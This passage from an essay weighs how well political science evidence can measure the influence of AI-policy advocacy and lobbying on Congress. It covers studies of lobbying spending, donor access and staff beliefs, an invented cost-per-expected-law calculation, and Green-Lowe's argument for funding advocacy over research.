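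Success in advocacy often means that a bill did not pass. Most bills fail anyway, so a group that opposes one will usually get what it wants even if it does nothing. Officials may also cite a report to support a decision they had already made, so a citation alone does not show that the report changed their minds.

Political scientists have found partial ways around these problems, mostly by studying subjects other than AI.

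### Does the side with more money win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted to avoid studying only famous victories. They sampled lobbyists from federal disclosure reports, weighting the sample towards the most active organisations, and asked each one for the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for clinical social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

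On 58 of the issues, policy had not changed at all by the end. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

To test the effect of money, the team grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the team could compare sides, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47% of the time. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

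Money may still matter more than these figures suggest. Rich groups tend to attract rich opponents, and they often work alongside poor allies who share their successes and failures. Existing policy may already reflect what wealthy groups won earlier. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side won six of the seven times it defended existing policy. It got some change in five of the twelve cases where it wanted change, about the same rate as for all 98 issues.

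Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small top tier of established groups can influence policy even if total spending on the two sides cancels out. But Baumgartner and colleagues found no relationship between a side's success and whether it included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies.

The White House made a much larger difference. In the study's statistical model, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was.

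Events can also defeat a well-run campaign. In 2000, telecommunications companies and nearly 100 allied groups lobbied Congress to repeal a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised against them, and only two House members voted against the repeal. The Senate ran out of time, the federal budget surplus then disappeared, and the proposal died in committee. A funder who looked only at the result might have concluded that the lobbyists had done poor work.

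These findings are more than twenty years old, and most of the 98 issues concerned established programmes. Federal AI law has little history, so the opposing sides may be less evenly matched. The advantage of existing policy and the importance of the White House probably apply to AI policy too. Supporters of state AI laws have kept Congress from overriding those laws even though the president wanted preemption, an unlikely outcome under the model. That is some evidence that their coalition mattered. However, the 29% figure is based on only twelve issues and doesn't show which members were responsible.

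### Access to congressional offices

Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so a friendly vote after a gift is weak evidence that the gift influenced it. Donors may also give to politicians who are wavering, which can make the gifts look ineffective even if they work. Kalla and Broockman avoided both problems by running an experiment, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

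In summer 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices to meet some of its local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns. Emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called the supporters "active political donors", while emails to the other 127 called them "concerned constituents".

The representative or chief of staff met the visitors in 12.5% of the offices that knew the visitors were donors, compared with 2.4% of the others. The counts were eight offices and three, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. About half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, but visitors known to be donors saw more senior people.

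The experiment can't show whether this access changed policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no evidence that donors got better access to local governments in five states. But they tested public-records requests, which officials have less freedom to refuse than meetings.

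In AI policy, the congressional result is most relevant to networks like Brad Carson's, which include both an advocacy group and super PACs. CREDO's emails did not say whom the visitors had given money to, so a group might get better access just because offices know it has politically active donors. Even a charity could benefit if its supporters give to campaigns. The experiment covered one liberal group and one bill, so it is a guess whether aides treat AI groups this way.

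### What congressional staff believe

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) examined how well senior aides understand voters. In August 2016 the researchers surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and 101 people from 91 offices replied, a response rate of 9.6%. The aides estimated how many people in their district or state supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared these guesses with estimates from large polls.

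Most of the aides were badly wrong. For example, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors, though such groups may simply have closer ties to offices that already share their views.

The researchers also used a list experiment, which lets people admit something embarrassing without saying it directly. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The average answer was 2.84 for the first half and 3.30 for the second, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a contributor.

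With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. An aide might also learn something from a contributor without caring about the contribution. The study did not measure effects on legislation.

All five policies were prominent, and Congress had recently considered each of them. Aides probably have weaker views on AI and know less about what their constituents think of it, so outside groups may be able to influence them more. The survey had no questions about AI, so it cannot confirm this.

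### Which research officials cite

Citations leave a public record, so researchers can study far more of them than meetings. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about 2 million American policy documents from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations between 1998 and 2021. Among the policy documents that government bodies cited, those that drew on scientific papers came from think tanks more often than from any other source, while the rest usually came from other parts of government.

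Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. If committees start citing Data & Society more and Cato less in 2027, the new majority could explain the change even if neither organisation has become more or less persuasive.

Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025) describes related research on committee reports, hearings and 191,118 think-tank documents. The two parties cited different scientific sources, and Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, asks whether the parties use science selectively to support what they already believe. Furnas and Wang's later *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026) looked for papers that both parties cite. Both parties cited only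 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science*.

That figure is low partly because the researchers counted about 425,000 citations, or roughly two per paper, and a paper with only one citation cannot appear on both sides.

Kim and colleagues found that documents citing scientific papers were less confined to one ideological camp. This is somewhat encouraging for think tanks, but the pattern could arise because less divisive subjects attract more scientific research. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a major subject in Congress. They also warn that citations leave out lobbying, private briefings and staff moves, which make up much of a governance director's work.

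### What groups and funders count

Groups tend to report what they can easily count. In the appeal for the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe separated "outputs" from "outcomes". The outputs included congressional meetings, 46 media appearances, 122 blog posts and 14 research papers. The outcomes included edits that offices had accepted and three press releases in which a bill's sponsor quoted the group's endorsement.

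A count of meetings shows effort and some willingness to listen, but it treats a meeting with a junior aide the same as one with a chief of staff. Staff seniority was the main difference between the meetings constituents and donors got in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. Green-Lowe admits that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two, because offices would rather humour them than offend them. He puts more weight on senior staff contacting his group for advice. This is better evidence of trust. However, *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, found that congressional offices also reach out to collect stakeholders' opinions, so an office could ask several groups for advice and follow none of it.

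Matching text is stronger evidence of influence. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. They found that 78% of the documents cited TeachAI, a nonprofit, and that some states had copied its model guidance almost word for word. But this guidance is not binding, and an education department can publish it without a vote in the legislature. Many more people work on a federal bill, so the wording may change even when a group's idea survives, as location checks did in the chip-tracking bill. Comparing texts could miss that group's influence.

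Even a close match does not prove persuasion. Green-Lowe lists among his group's outcomes a letter from Representative Tom Kean Jr. to AI executives that echoed language from the group's candidate survey. The group had endorsed Kean after he pledged to promote AI safety, so he may have needed little persuading.

Funders of fellowships can count how many former fellows work in government. Some evidence suggests that such staff matter. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite research by Montgomery and Nyhan showing that members of Congress who exchange more senior staff behave more alike than one would otherwise expect. But a former fellow may not work on AI or may disagree with the funder.

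### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a group spends $2 million on a bill and raises its chance of passing from 10% to 12%. If the group did the same for 100 similar bills, it would spend $200 million and two more of them would become law on average. The cost is therefore $100 million per "expected law".

If the group is too optimistic and the true gain is only 0.2 percentage points, the cost per expected law rises to $1 billion.

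| | Chance rises from 10% to 12% | Chance rises from 10% to 10.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per expected law | $100 million | $1 billion |
| If the bill passes, chance that the group made the difference | 1 in 6 | 1 in 51 |
| Similar bills needed to detect the gain | About 7,700 | About 710,000 |

The second row assumes that the group's work never hurts a bill. The last row assumes that the group helps half the bills, chosen at random, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a standard statistical test.

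Nobody has thousands of similar AI bills to compare, so an honest director could believe either a small or a large estimate of how much their work raised a bill's chance of passing. The bill would probably fail in both cases. If it passed, the director could point to the same meetings and accepted edits whichever estimate was right.

A law that greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe could be cheap at $100 million, but the same amount could be wasted on a law that no agency enforces.

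### Do donors overfund research?

Green-Lowe argued in the same appeal that people worried about AI safety should spend more on advocacy and less on research. He wrote that members of Congress want laws that are both well designed and politically popular, so they don't decide only on an analysis of which policy is best. In his view, someone also has to tell them exactly what to do and show them who supports it.

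He gives the example of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill that would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies selling synthetic DNA. The bill was meant to make it harder for terrorists to design a biological weapon with AI and order the parts by mail. His organisation was the only one listed as an endorser, which he called "pretty insane". He thinks Congress takes such silence as a sign that experts don't consider the risk important.

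An endorsement takes very few resources compared with a research report, so this is a good example of neglected advocacy. But it doesn't show that more endorsements would have passed the bill, since by Green-Lowe's own account almost nothing passed in that Congress.

He also sees relationships with aides as preparation for a crisis. If a serious AI accident made Congress want strong legislation, he expects aides would turn to people they already knew. Jeffrey Berry, one of the researchers behind the 98-issue study, had earlier found that liberal citizens' groups succeeded partly by working on the same issues for years. That supports Green-Lowe's case for lasting funding, but it gives little support for cutting research, because those groups also employed recognised experts.

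Advocates also need a sound proposal to promote, such as the think tanks' methods for tracking chips. Congress rarely repeals its own laws, which Green-Lowe gives as a reason to focus on it. But that permanence also means a badly designed proposal could do lasting damage, so the research should come first.

Some of the funders who turned down his group before it closed no longer saw politics as a good way to make AI safer. The 98-issue study supports their doubts about quick results. It doesn't show that research works any better, since a new law proposed in a report still has to pass the same Congress.

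Whether another lobbyist or another researcher would add more may depend on how many of each the field already has. If it has fifty researchers and two lobbyists, a third lobbyist will probably add more than another researcher.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute. A group could randomly assign congressional offices to receive a research report, a meeting, both or neither, then compare how many members in each of the four sets cosponsored a bill.

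The small size of Congress is the main obstacle to measuring influence by contacting some offices and not others. Even if an advocacy group split all 535 offices into two sets, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise in cosponsorship from 5% to 12%, but would probably miss a rise from 5% to 8%. Aides also talk to one another, so some of the offices the group didn't contact would hear its arguments anyway.

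A bill with cosponsors may still never become law. To study which bills do, funders could adapt the method of Baumgartner and colleagues by choosing AI bills at random soon after members introduce them. They would record the research behind each bill, who lobbied for it and what each group expected to happen, then check the results four years later. Green-Lowe's argument would look weak if well-researched bills without advocates did as well as those with them. If the bills without advocates nearly always stalled while the others advanced, his argument would look much stronger, although lobbyists may simply have chosen the bills most likely to pass.
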